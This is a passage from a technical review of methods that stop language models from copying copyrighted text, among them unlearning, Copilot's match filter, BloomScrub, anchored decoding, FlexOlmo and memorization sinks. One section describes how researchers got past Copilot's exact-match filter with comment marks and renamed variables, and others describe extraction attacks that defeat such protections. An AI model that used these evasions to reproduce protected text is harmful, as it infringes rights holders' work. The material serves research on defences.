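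Takedown requests would reach a real developer one after another, which makes unlearning harder. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, removed books one at a time, among them *Pride and Prejudice* and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Their method trains a copy of the model on the book, then moves the weights of the original the same distance in the opposite direction:

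new weight = old weight − (weight after training on the book − old weight)

The unlearning method tested by Dou and colleagues reverses the changes that training on a book makes to a model's weights. If training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, unlearning sets it to 0.47. To limit the damage, the method changes only the weights that the book affects most. Dou and colleagues report that it balanced reduced copying and general ability better than the other methods. System prompts and the MemFree blocklist failed to prevent copying, and many of the competing unlearning methods ruined the model as unlearning requests accumulated. With one model, Mistral 7B, the researchers stopped after six books because so many methods had collapsed. They measured overlap with the original text and general ability, so the results don't show whether the model could still recall facts from the books, such as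 whom a character marries.

### GitHub Copilot's filter for public code

Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, has had a copyright filter since June 2022. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes the original version as an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, even if the spacing differs.

The current threshold is similar. According to GitHub, Copilot compares each suggestion, together with the surrounding code, in stretches of about 150 characters, or roughly four lines. GitHub's documentation doesn't define a near match, but in it the company promises that if the user chooses to block matches, Copilot won't show a suggestion with "a match, or a near match". Microsoft, which owns GitHub, makes the weaker claim in a post about legal protection for customers that the filter "helps prevent" close matches.

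The comparison covers all public repositories on GitHub, but not private ones or code published elsewhere. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so very new code may be missing. Matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. Some Copilot products can't block matches and instead display a link to the similar code and its licence. The cloud agent, which carries out whole programming tasks by itself, records these links in its session log. A link may be more useful than a block to a programmer whose project can comply with the licence, but the programmer has to do the checking.

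### Why blocking exact matches gives a false sense of safety

Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot's filter in 2022 with a well-known function from the video game *Quake* that quickly estimates one divided by a square root. When they typed the function's opening lines, the filter stopped Copilot from completing it. When they put a comment mark in front of each line, Copilot wrote out the whole function as comments. When they used French variable names in the prompt, Copilot wrote the same algorithm and gave the remaining variables French names.

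Copilot's output also got past the filter without any such tricks. Given the start of a common software licence, Copilot continued with nearly the same text but with odd capital letters and small errors. Similarly, the larger commercial models GPT-3 and PaLM often continued famous speeches, song lyrics and the openings of novels almost word for word, even when the researchers had doubled the spaces or removed the capitals from the prompt.

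In tests on open models with up to 6 billion parameters, MemFree's filtering of exact matches made most continuations much less similar to the originals. But text with no exact matches can still be copied. When Ippolito and colleagues also counted near copies, they found up to twice as much memorized text. They warn that a looser definition of copying would cause more false alarms, and that nobody can list in advance every style that might disguise a copy.

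GitHub now says its filter catches near matches, which may cover some of these cases, but its documentation gives no figure for how many copies the filter misses.

### Finding quotations and rewriting them

MemFree corrects a copy one token at a time, after the model has already written most of the sequence. BloomScrub, described by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, works on the complete answer. It uses a Bloom filter of 25-character sequences to find quotations and joins overlapping matches into longer ones. If any quotation is too long, a second language model rewrites the answer using a list of the quoted passages. BloomScrub repeats the search and the rewriting up to a set limit. If a long quotation still remains, it can refuse to answer.

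The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained further on about 28,000 *New York Times* articles or 10,000 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. The table shows the length, in characters, of the longest run of text that any answer shared with the true continuation, and the score on questions about the articles' facts.

| Method | Longest run, *Times* | Longest run, CNN and *Mail* | Facts, *Times* | Facts, CNN and *Mail* |
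|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 542 | 314 | 47.9 | 27.7 |
| System prompt | 542 | 575 | 44.2 | 27.4 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 | 45.0 | 25.8 |
| R-CAD | 291 | 218 | 47.9 | 27.7 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

The length of the longest copied passage matters because one long passage can be enough for a lawsuit. The system prompt did not shorten the longest copied passage for the *Times* articles, and for the others it was longer with the prompt than without it. BloomScrub nearly eliminated quotations of more than 100 characters, which appeared in around 20% of unfiltered answers. Quotations of more than 50 characters remained in 10.9% of answers based on the *Times* and 5.6% of the others. Refusing to give those answers reduced both figures to zero, with a small loss of relevance.

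Some of the remaining quotations were harmless, such as the 62-character name "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints". A rewriting model can sensibly leave the name alone, but MemFree would have to misspell it, and a strict refusal rule would block any answer containing it.

The guarantee that Zhang, Yu and colleagues call certified covers only exact quotations from texts in the filter. They leave close paraphrases as an open problem. R-CAD beat BloomScrub on average similarity to the CNN and *Mail* articles, with a win rate of 65.3% against 52.7%. BloomScrub also makes the user wait, because it can't start rewriting until the model has finished.

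### A built-in control on the same tests

In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025) provide the most direct evidence for built-in control of copying, although their method steers a trained model and doesn't change its architecture. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how reliably each was more active on protected text than on general text. While the model writes, their method sets any of the top 1,000 features to zero if its activation exceeds a threshold.

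The researchers ran CoTaEval's tests on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. These are the results for news articles.

| Method | Win rate, Gemma 2 | Facts, blocked articles, Gemma 2 | Win rate, Llama 3 | Facts, blocked articles, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 60.9 | 16.3% | 59.3 |
| System prompt | 25.3% | 60.2 | 24.7% | 59.2 |
| MemFree | 64.5% | 55.9 | 64.3% | 53.5 |
| R-CAD | 64.1% | 58.5 | 66.9% | 58.8 |
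| SCOPE | 71.7% | 59.4 | 70.2% | 59.2 |

SCOPE also had the highest win rate on books, and it lowered MMLU scores by less than one point. This is better than the earlier steering tests suggested, since simple steering vectors had almost no control over exact words. SCOPE may not need that control, because pushing the model away from a passage in any direction reduces the overlap. The comparison leaves out BloomScrub, and because it uses win rates, it doesn't show the length of the longest passage still copied.

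The features are also unlikely to represent copyright. Zhang, Hu and Wan interpreted them as concepts such as character dialogue and plot transitions, which are just as common in novels whose copyright has expired. They answer that the model still did well on similar texts that were not blocked, and that amplifying the features made it copy more. But the tests on similar texts asked for facts and summaries, so they did not measure whether a novelist using the model would get worse dialogue.

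## Anchored Decoding, which limits copying with a second model trained on open text

MemFree, R-CAD and SCOPE all need copies of the texts they protect. Anchored decoding, a 2026 method from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, instead uses a second language model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The researchers call this model "safe" and the main model, whose training data may include copyrighted books, "risky". Both models score every possible next token, and the program combines their scores so that the output stays close to what the safe model might have written.

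Anchored Decoding lies between an output filter and a built-in control. Like MemFree, it acts on the choice of each token without changing the main model's weights. But what it restricts depends on the second model's training data, which the developer has to control from the start.

### Near access-freeness

The guarantee behind the method is older. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, start from US law, under which a copyright holder has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. They compare a model with a safe one that had no access to the work. The model is "near access-free" if, for every prompt, the probabilities of its answers diverge from the safe model's by no more than a limit K:

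D(p ‖ safe) ≤ K

There are two main ways to measure the divergence D. The stricter one takes the largest value of log(p(y)/safe(y)) over all possible answers y. With K in bits, this gives a direct limit on copying:

p(copy) ≤ 2^K × safe(copy)

If the safe model has a 2^−300 chance of writing a passage by accident and K is 100 bits, the other model's chance is at most 2^−200.

Anchored decoding mainly uses the other measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the same logarithm over the model's answers. The researchers measure it in nats, which are based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The average can stay low even if a few answers diverge a lot. Vyas and colleagues prove a similar limit on copying for this measure, but the limit holds only if the logarithm usually stays close to its average, and it includes an extra term for the times when it doesn't.

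### Combining two predictions

For each token y, the program calculates a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities:

p(y) = safe(y)^w × risky(y)^(1 − w) / Z

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For each token, the program uses the smallest w that keeps the mixture's divergence from the safe model's prediction within that token's budget. If the risky model's own prediction is within the budget, the program uses it unchanged. If the budget is zero, it uses the safe model alone.

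Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one of them continues a memorized passage.

| Token | Risky model | Safe model | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Other | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

With w = 0.5, the copied token gets √(0.99 × 0.10) = 0.315 and the other token gets √(0.01 × 0.90) = 0.095. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. The KL divergence from the open-text model is 0.77 × ln(0.77/0.10) + 0.23 × ln(0.23/0.90), or about 1.25 nats.

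The copied token is still more likely, but small differences multiply over a long passage. The risky model alone would write 20 such tokens in a row with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. The mixture would do so with a probability of about 0.5%.

### A running budget, with a deduction for suspicious prompts

The developer sets an allowance of k nats per token, so an answer of up to 200 tokens has a total budget K of 200k. When the models agree, a token costs almost nothing, and the program saves the rest of its allowance for later. Counting tokens from t = 0, the budget for each is

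budget(t) = max(0, (t + 1)k − amount already spent − debt)

The debt reduces the budget when the risky model seems to have memorized the prompt. For each token of the prompt, the program calculates the logarithm of the ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's. The debt is the average of the five largest values, with negative ones counted as zero. If the risky model gave each of those five tokens a probability of 0.9 and the safe model gave each 0.02, the debt would be ln 45, or about 3.8 nats. With k = 1.5, the budget for the first two output tokens would then be zero, so the safe model alone would choose them, and the third would have a budget of 0.7.

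The deduction falls on the first few tokens because copying usually starts there. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B continue passages from novels, most copied runs began near the start of the continuation. Removing the deduction worsened the trade-off between copying and quality, as did giving every token the same fixed budget.

### Tests on novels and biographies

*Anchored Decoding* tests the method on passages from 16 novels still under copyright, including *The Hunger Games* and *A Game of Thrones*. The six model pairs combine three risky models with two safe ones, Comma 7B and TinyComma 1.8B, which the researchers trained themselves. In five pairs, the models split text into different tokens, so the program combines their predictions one byte at a time (usually one letter in English).

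Six measures of overlap compare each continuation with the original. For each measure, the researchers calculate how much of the gap between the two models a method closes:

gap closed = (risky model's copying − method's copying) / (risky model's copying − safe model's copying)

They average the six results and set 75% as the threshold for high protection. A language model grades the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that a web search supports.

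Two of the competing methods also use a second model. CP-Fuse, introduced in *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), combines two models trained on separate parts of the data and keeps the answer about equally likely under both. A passage that only one model has memorized is very unlikely under the other, so the combination avoids it.

*A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi, 2025) introduces TokenSwap, which replaces the large model's probabilities for common words such as "the" and "because" with those from a small model, scaled so that their total stays the same. If the large model gives "the" 0.90 and "a" 0.05, and the small one gives them 0.30 and 0.20, the new probabilities are 0.57 and 0.38. Eventually the program picks a different common word from the one in the memorized passage, and the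 copying stops.

These results are for Llama 3.1 70B, with TinyComma as the second model where a method needs one. The MemFree and R-CAD results come from the only settings that met the bar.

| Method | Average longest shared run, words | Continuations with high overlap | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 10.7 | 23.0% | 0.52 | 4.04 |
| TinyComma alone | 1.7 | 0% | 0.09 | 3.02 |
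| System prompt | 10.0 | 17.5% | 0.52 | 3.97 |
| MemFree | 2.6 | 1.7% | 0.37 | 3.18 |
| R-CAD | 3.1 | 2.1% | 0.37 | 3.38 |
| CP-Fuse | 2.3 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| TokenSwap | 2.6 | 0.4% | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored decoding, k = 5 | 3.5 | 4.3% | 0.53 | 4.02 |
| Anchored decoding, k = 1.5 | 1.7 | 0% | 0.48 | 3.86 |

The researchers highlight the result for k = 5, the setting that produces the most useful text while still meeting the bar. At that setting, however, anchored decoding copies more than TokenSwap. The result for k = 1.5 is more convincing, because there anchored decoding beats TokenSwap on copying, factuality and fluency. Among the methods that met the bar, anchored decoding had the best factuality and fluency in all six pairs. System prompts never met the bar, and with Qwen 2.5 72B the prompt slightly increased copying.

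Some competing methods were at a disadvantage. CP-Fuse is meant for two equally capable models, not a strong one and a weak one. The researchers didn't know what the risky models had trained on, so they built MemFree's blocklist by searching a collection of books for the passage closest to each prompt. When they blocked sequences of five tokens, the longest shared run still averaged 6.6 words, which suggests the search often missed the right passage. A publisher with the full text of its own books could build a better list. The comparison also leaves out BloomScrub.

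Anchored decoding made Llama about 1.1 times slower, compared with 1.3 times for TokenSwap and CP-Fuse and 2 times for R-CAD. TinyComma is so much smaller than Llama that running it alongside Llama adds only about 2.6% to the computation. The byte-level version was 1.5 times slower, and calculating the debt delayed the first byte by more than three seconds.

### What the safe model doesn't know

The program can't distinguish a memorized passage from an unusual fact, because in both cases the risky model gives a token a high probability and the safe model gives it a low one. A tight budget therefore also suppresses knowledge that TinyComma lacks. In a sample biography of the South Korean singer IU, the program gave her correct date of birth at k = 0.5 but the wrong birthplace, Los Angeles. At k = 1 it correctly named Seoul. Biographies of obscure people needed a larger budget than those of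 famous people to recover their accuracy.

Other abilities declined less. At k = 1.5, the combined models solved 48.8% of a set of programming problems, compared with 50.6% for Llama alone and 1.8% for TinyComma. Answers to factual questions were about as accurate as Llama's, and summaries were slightly worse. A more capable safe model should reduce these losses because its predictions would differ from the risky model's less often.

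### Characters and plots

In an appendix, the researchers tested for copying that doesn't repeat the original's sentences. They gave the models one sentence from a novel's plot summary, asked for a story, and counted how often the story named more than three of the novel's main characters. Anchored decoding gave a better trade-off between this overlap and fluency than system prompts, TokenSwap or CP-Fuse. They turned off the debt for this test because it could make the stories less fluent.

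The result is encouraging because a blocklist of word sequences doesn't stop a model from reusing a novel's characters. But the test was small and counted only names, so a story that followed the novel scene by scene with new names would have passed. The researchers also mention requests for a chapter in Spanish or in capital letters, but they did not test them.

### How much the guarantee rules out

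The guarantee limits divergence from the safe model, but at the settings the researchers tested, it can still allow a great deal of copying. At k = 5, the budget for 200 tokens is 1,000 nats. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage from a novel a probability of 0.10. A program that always copied the passage would diverge by 200 × ln 10, or about 461 nats, which is well within the limit. The fall in copying at this setting must therefore have another cause, probably the debt and the early words to which the safe model assigns very low probability.

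At k = 1.5, the total budget is 300 nats, so the guarantee rules out copying that page every time. But the program can still use nats it saved earlier to copy later in an answer. After 100 ordinary tokens that use almost none, it has saved 150 nats. Using the risky model's prediction unchanged in the two-token example takes about 2.2 nats per token, 0.7 more than the allowance. The saved nats would cover that difference for the rest of the answer.

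Averaging weakens the guarantee further. The 20 copied tokens in the example use about 25 nats in total. If that were a strict limit, the chance of the whole run would be at most e^25 × 0.10^20, less than one in a billion, but the actual chance is 0.5%. The researchers also tested a version with the strict measure, which never lets a token's probability exceed the safe model's by more than a factor of e^budget. With a budget of 1.25 nats, the copied token's probability could be at most 0.35, and the run of 20 would have a chance below one in a billion. This version gave a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factuality. It is probably the better choice for a developer who cares mainly about the guarantee.

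The 75% bar is also an average, so the program can meet it and still copy a long passage, which would matter more to a rights holder than the average. In one sample with k = 3, the byte-level program continued a scene from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. It changed the first word and then, a few words later, reproduced 40 consecutive words of the book. According to the published scores, that setting closes about 77% of the copying gap for that pair of models.

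The method also depends on keeping protected text out of the safe model's training data. If a blogger quotes a page of a novel and releases the post under an open licence, the safe model may memorize the page too. Both models would then favour the same words, and the method would do little to prevent copying. The same happens when a user pastes the page into the prompt, because even a model that was not trained on the novel can repeat text in its prompt. Vyas and colleagues accept this result and compare it to pasting text into a word processor. But it means anchored decoding offers little protection when a chatbot with web search retrieves an article and repeats it.

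### Criticism of near access-freeness

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can still reproduce its training data word for word. One proof concerns the main algorithm of Vyas and colleagues, which trains two models on separate halves of the data, gives each answer the lower of their two probabilities, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose one model always responds to a description of a certain poem with the poem itself. Every other answer then gets a probability of zero, so rescaling raises the poem's probability to one, even if the second model gave it a tiny probability. The algorithm's limit varies with the prompt, and for this prompt it is too high to prevent copying.

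Anchored decoding has a fixed K, so another of Cohen's proofs is more relevant. In that proof, a safe model only flips coins, and a second model responds to the prompt "1" with the first bit of its training data, to "2" with the second bit, and so on. Each answer is only one bit away from a coin flip, so the second model is near access-free with K = 1. But a user who sends enough prompts can recover all the training data. Anchored decoding also starts a new budget with each answer, so its guarantee doesn't cover a user who requests a novel one page at a time.

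Both proofs use models designed to leak and don't show how often an ordinary model would leak. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings and objects mainly to calling it provable copyright protection. Vyas and colleagues had already written that their work cannot guarantee the absence of infringement in all settings. The anchored decoding paper likewise says that its guarantee doesn't certify that a text is lawful, and recommends using the method alongside other safeguards.

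Cohen also describes experimental evidence against the earlier algorithms, from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator. Repeating a prompt and keeping the closest match raised the chance of an infringing image from 0.40% to 13.64%, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with specially designed prompts. Cohen considers this strong evidence that the algorithms are weak, but notes that the attackers tested a modified algorithm and that their results don't apply to a fixed K.

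Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann raise a legal objection. They argue that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that comparing the model with one that lacked access to the work would fail as a legal defence, and thinks any protection comes from making similar output unlikely. If they are right, a developer using anchored decoding should rely on measurements of how much the model copies and treat K as a setting to tune.

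Cohen proposes a different standard. If a user would be very unlikely to copy a work using a model that had never trained on it, the user should also be unlikely to copy it using the real model, however many prompts they send. He proves that differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single document, can meet this standard. But the proof requires that at most one document in the training data derives from any copyrighted work, and Cohen calls it hopeless to build a dataset that meets this condition and is large enough to train a general language model from scratch.

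### The suggestion to use it for safety policies

The researchers suggest that the same method could enforce safety policies if the developer chose a suitable safe model, but they did not test this, and there appears to be no published test of anchored decoding on violence or drugs. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) describe a related method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, also inspired by Vyas and colleagues. It combines several models and gives no answer when they don't agree enough. They tested it on artificial probability distributions and image generation.

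For drugs, the developer would need a safe model that knew no recipes, perhaps one trained on filtered data as in *Deep Ignorance*. The budget for total divergence from that model would also have to be much tighter, because a drug recipe may depend on one reagent and one temperature. Copying a page takes hundreds of tokens, so a looser budget can prevent it while letting the risky model supply an occasional word. Vyas and colleagues similarly argue that leaking even a few bits can seriously harm privacy but is unlikely to infringe a copyright.

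Violence would be even harder to limit this way, because a model trained on open text would also have learned to write about it. When both models are likely to produce a violent sentence, Anchored Decoding would leave it unchanged.

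## FlexOlmo and Memorization Sinks, which keep protected text in removable parts

Anchored decoding protects a novel by comparing the main model with a second model that never trained on the novel. A developer can also train on the novel and confine what the model learns from it to weights it can later delete. GRAM and SGTM do this for subjects, but copyright belongs to particular owners and covers particular texts. Of two methods from July 2025, FlexOlmo gives each data owner a removable part of the model, and Memorization Sinks collects the word-for-word memory of individual texts in removable weights.

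### How FlexOlmo joins separately trained experts

*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model designed for organisations that can't hand over their data, such as hospitals and financial firms, and for data that only some people may use. A licence may allow research but forbid commercial use, or it may expire. The researchers also suggest putting toxic text in a part of the model that is switched on for toxicity research and off for the general public. They did not test this, and they don't mention drugs.

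FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model, like those that REX modifies, so a router picks a few experts in each layer for every token. Developers normally train all the experts and the router together. FlexOlmo's developer and the data owners divide the work:

1. The developer trains an ordinary model on public text.
2. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second expert to every layer, which starts as a duplicate of the public one.
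3. The owner trains only the new experts and their part of the router on its own data. Everything from the public model stays frozen.
4. The owner sends back the new weights but not the data, and the developer puts all the owners' experts into one model.

Each layer adds together the outputs of several experts, which works only if the experts represent text in compatible ways. Every owner's expert is trained to work beside the same frozen public model, so experts that never trained together can still be combined. In a test with four experts, leaving out this training lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8, close to the public model's 36.9.

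The router also needs a common reference. For a hidden state x, the score of expert i is

score(i) = r(i) · x + b(i)

where r(i) is a list of numbers that belongs to the expert and b(i) is a negative constant. The owner starts r(i) as the average of lists representing a sample of its documents, then adjusts it in training. The highest-scoring experts process the token, and experts with higher scores get more weight.

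Suppose a newspaper's expert scores 2 on its own articles and the public expert scores 1, while in a hospital's trained copy the hospital's expert scores 12 on medical notes and the public expert scores 11. Each owner's expert leads the public one by a point, but in the combined model the hospital's expert might score highest even on a football report. Freezing the public expert's list puts all owners on the same scale. The negative constant also helps, because each expert is trained only to outscore the public one, never the other owners' experts, and the constant lets an expert win only when its lead is clear.

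Removing an expert is simple and requires no retraining. Suppose the model uses two experts per token, and on a sentence about an election the news expert scores 2, the public expert 1 and the code expert −1. The news expert gets 73% of the weight and the public expert 27%. If the newspaper withdraws, the developer deletes its experts and its list in the router. The public expert then gets 88% and the code expert 12%.

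### What the combined model gains

The full model has 37 billion parameters, of which it uses 20 billion at a time. It combines the public expert with seven others, each trained on one dataset: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths or Reddit. Shi and colleagues built these seven datasets to imitate closed ones. The table shows some of the scores, all out of 100.

| Model | MMLU | Maths | Code | News writing | Poetry | Average of all tests |
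|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 55.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 47.8 | 42.4 |
| News expert alone | 36.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 26.9 | 32.5 |
| Creative writing expert alone | 31.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 56.9 | 67.5 | 31.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 60.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 62.2 | 52.4 |

Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model. The averages in the table rise by 24%, so the 41% presumably comes from a different way of averaging. About half of the rise in the table comes from maths and code, where the public model was very weak. The gains in news and poetry, which matter more to publishers, were 4.7 and 14.4 points.

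The experts did poorly on their own partly because of how they were tested. Shi and colleagues tested each expert without the public one, although the two are meant to work together. *FlexMoRE* (2026), a follow-up that replaces the owners' full-size experts with much smaller add-ons, points this out and tests the two together. Another follow-up, *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), extends modular training to post-training, the stage in which a model learns to behave as an assistant.

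Keeping the owners' data separate reduces performance only slightly. The four-expert version averaged 47.8, compared with 46.3 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model that trained on pooled data with the same amount of computation. The ordinary model reached 51.5 with twice the computation, which let it train on all the data. However, running FlexOlmo with three active experts took 2.5 times as much computation per token as running an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

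### Opting out of news, and extracting maths

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but was largely unaffected on unrelated tasks. To test news writing, they gave the model the first 32 tokens of an article and had another language model grade the continuation for journalistic quality, coherence and clarity. The public model scored 76.0 on this test without any news expert, so the model may lose little of its skill at writing news if a newspaper withdraws.

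This test measures writing ability. A lower grade for journalism doesn't show whether the model has stopped reproducing a newspaper's articles, which the newspaper would also want to know.

To measure copying from the maths data, the researchers took the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents and had each model write ten continuations of 256 tokens for each one. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was 90% similar to the original, based on how many characters would have to be changed to make them match.

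| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the maths data | 0.1% |
| Maths expert alone | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the maths expert | 0.7% |

The public model's 0.1% extraction rate seems to come from openings with only one likely continuation. The test extracted 60% of the training documents from a model that the researchers had deliberately overtrained on a small dataset, which shows that the test can detect memorization. Combining the maths expert with the others more than halved the extraction rate but didn't bring it down to the public model's level. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of private or sensitive data use differentially private training.

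The FlexOlmo paper does not report a test of the combined model with the maths expert removed, which is the most relevant case for an opt-out. The memorization rate in that case should be close to 0.1%. The paper also calls its rates a likely upper bound, because the maths dataset was the smallest and the expert trained on it three times. But the paper's own figures show that the Reddit dataset was smaller, with 9.9 billion tokens compared with 20.3 billion for maths. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, so the Reddit expert would have trained on its data about five times and may have memorized more.

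### What the opt-out guarantee covers

Unlike unlearning, FlexOlmo guarantees that removing an expert completely removes the influence of its dataset. In the basic version, this follows from the design, because the owner's data changed only the owner's weights. Deleting those weights leaves the model that would have existed if the owner had never taken part.

An optional last step slightly weakens the guarantee. The developer can tune the combined router on public documents that resemble each owner's data, which raised the average score from 51.3 to 52.4. A classifier trained on the owner's data picks these documents, so that data may slightly and indirectly influence the rest of the router. A cautious developer could skip this step or repeat it after an owner leaves.

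The larger limitation is that the guarantee covers a single dataset, and a copyrighted work can also appear in others. If a blogger has quoted a newspaper's article, the public expert may memorize the quotation, as anchored decoding's safe model might, and removing the newspaper's expert won't remove it. The Reddit expert could memorize another copy if someone pasted the article into a discussion. Shi and colleagues built their datasets not to overlap, so their tests don't measure how much protected text would remain after an expert is removed. To remove these copies, the developer would have to search all the other data for the newspaper's sentences, including slightly altered ones.

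An opt-out also works only if whoever runs the model applies it, because anyone who has downloaded the expert can keep using it. Sharing the weights may also reveal something about the data. *MetaMoE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that FlexOlmo's router exposes the average representation of an owner's private documents. Further training changes that average, and even the exact average would probably reveal more about the documents' subjects than about their wording.

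### Why memorized text is hard to remove afterwards

FlexOlmo needs a separate dataset from each owner, but most protected text in a web crawl is not sorted by owner. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a method that needs only a way to recognise repeated text. Like the smaller blocklist that Ippolito and colleagues built, it targets only texts that appear more than once.

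"Memorization Sinks" first tests whether a developer could find and delete memorized text in a finished model. The test used a model with about 344 million parameters, trained on 20,000 children's stories once each and on another 100 stories 128 times each. Two existing methods for locating the neurons that store a text worked better on random strings of tokens than on ordinary stories. For the stories, deleting those neurons either left much of the memorized text in place or damaged the model.

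The likely reason is that a model memorizes an ordinary story partly with the same weights it uses to predict any story. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, training favors this arrangement because it tends to find solutions whose weights have a small sum of squares. One new weight of 1 adds 1 to that sum, while four weights of 0.25 add only 0.25 in total. Training therefore tends to spread a memory over many weights that already have other uses.

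Memorization Sinks also tests a simple form of gradient routing, in which repeated stories changed only a reserved group of neurons and all other stories changed only the rest. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories, so the model was worse at predicting new stories. Deleting the reserved neurons made it worse still, because the general neurons had come to depend on them. SGTM reduces this dependence by switching off its reserved weights for ordinary text.

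### How memorization sinks work

Ghosal and colleagues solve both problems by letting the general neurons learn from every text and giving each text some extra neurons, which they call memorization sinks.

1. In each layer, the developer marks some neurons as shared and puts the rest in a pool of sinks. In the story test, 70% were shared.
2. The program gives every text an ID, which determines the sinks that are active for that text. In the story test, this was 30% of the pool.
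3. When the model trains on the text, it uses and updates the shared neurons and those sinks. Whenever the text comes up again, the same sinks are active.
4. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

Every text shares its sinks with other texts. The model in the story test has 4,096 neurons of this kind per layer, so the pool contains about 1,229 sinks, and each text uses about 369 of them. Two texts share an average of about 111. But each sink is active for only about 30% of the texts, so other texts overwrite its contents less often.

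This difference in overwriting is what moves the memory into the sinks. A simplified version of the argument is

memory left = gain × repetitions − loss × other texts × share of those texts that use the neurons

Suppose a model sees a story 100 times, and each time the shared neurons and the story's sink neurons both gain 1 unit of memory. The model also trains on 9,000 other texts, each of which erases 0.01 units from the neurons it uses. All of these texts use the shared neurons, which keep 100 − 90 = 10 units. Only 2,700 of them use the story's sink neurons, which keep 100 − 27 = 73 units. General knowledge such as grammar stays in the shared neurons because nearly every text reinforces it.

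### What deleting the sinks achieved

In the story test, an ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero, meaning that it had memorized them almost completely. After the sinks were deleted from a model trained with them, its loss on those stories was about 66% of that of a model that had not memorized them. On new stories, it did about as well as the ordinary model and better than a model that had never trained on the repeated stories. The method therefore raised general loss very little, though the increase was larger in smaller models.

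Ghosal and colleagues then trained one model with 360 million parameters on 1 billion tokens and another with 1.7 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens, mostly web text with some repeated children's stories. With ordinary training, the loss was about 200 times lower on the repeated stories than on new ones. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of this gap. Both models still predicted new stories about as well as or better than models that had seen each training story only once.

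Closing half the gap in loss can make long copies much less likely. If the loss on new stories is 1.5, a loss 200 times lower is 0.0075, and the model would reproduce 20 tokens in a row with a probability of about 86%. Halfway between the two, the loss is about 0.75, and the probability is less than one in a million. But this calculation assumes that the loss is the same for every token, and an average could hide a few passages that the model has still memorized perfectly. Ghosal and colleagues measured loss, not copied text, and leave attempts to extract the stories for future work.

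The method also depends on recognising repeated texts, so that each copy gets the same ID. It still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had wrong IDs, but at 50% it isolated the memorised text much less well. In the larger tests, the ID came from a hash of the document's exact tokens, so a novel with a new preface would get a different ID and different sinks. A developer would have to group such near-duplicates first, which is hard across a web crawl.

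Deleting the sinks before release would protect a model with public weights, since users couldn't switch them back on. But the published tests used small models, and there appears to be no larger follow-up.

### The goldfish loss, which skips some of the words

A simpler way to prevent memorization is never to train the model on every word of a passage. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, leave a fraction of the tokens, 1/k, out of the training loss:

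loss = average of −log p over the tokens that are not skipped

The goldfish loss resembles the masked version of SLUNG, except that the skipped tokens are scattered through all the text instead of marking high-risk content. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context for later ones. To reproduce the passage later, it has to predict each skipped token from its general knowledge, and one wrong prediction usually makes the output diverge from the original. The goldfish loss is a built-in control but not an architectural one, because it creates no removable part of the model.

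In an example from Hans and colleagues, a model that predicts each memorized token with probability 0.999 reproduces 256 tokens in a row 77.4% of the time. If the model has to guess every third token and gets each right with probability 0.95, the figure falls to about 1.1%. For 16 tokens, it falls only from 98.4% to 75.3%, so the method does much less to prevent short quotations.

The program must skip the same tokens every time a passage appears. If it chose a new random quarter each time, nearly every token would eventually count towards the loss, and the model would learn the whole passage. Hans and colleagues therefore base the choice on a hash of the preceding tokens, 13 of them in their recommended setting. If a paragraph appears on two websites with different advertisements around it, the program skips the same tokens in both copies, apart from the first few.

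In an extreme test, Llama 2 7B trained 100 times on each of 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them word for word with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4, although its continuations under the goldfish loss still overlapped with the originals about twice as much as those of a model that had never seen them. In a more realistic test, with 2,000 Wikipedia texts repeated 50 times among 20 billion tokens, the overlap under the goldfish loss was close to that of a model that had not trained on those texts.

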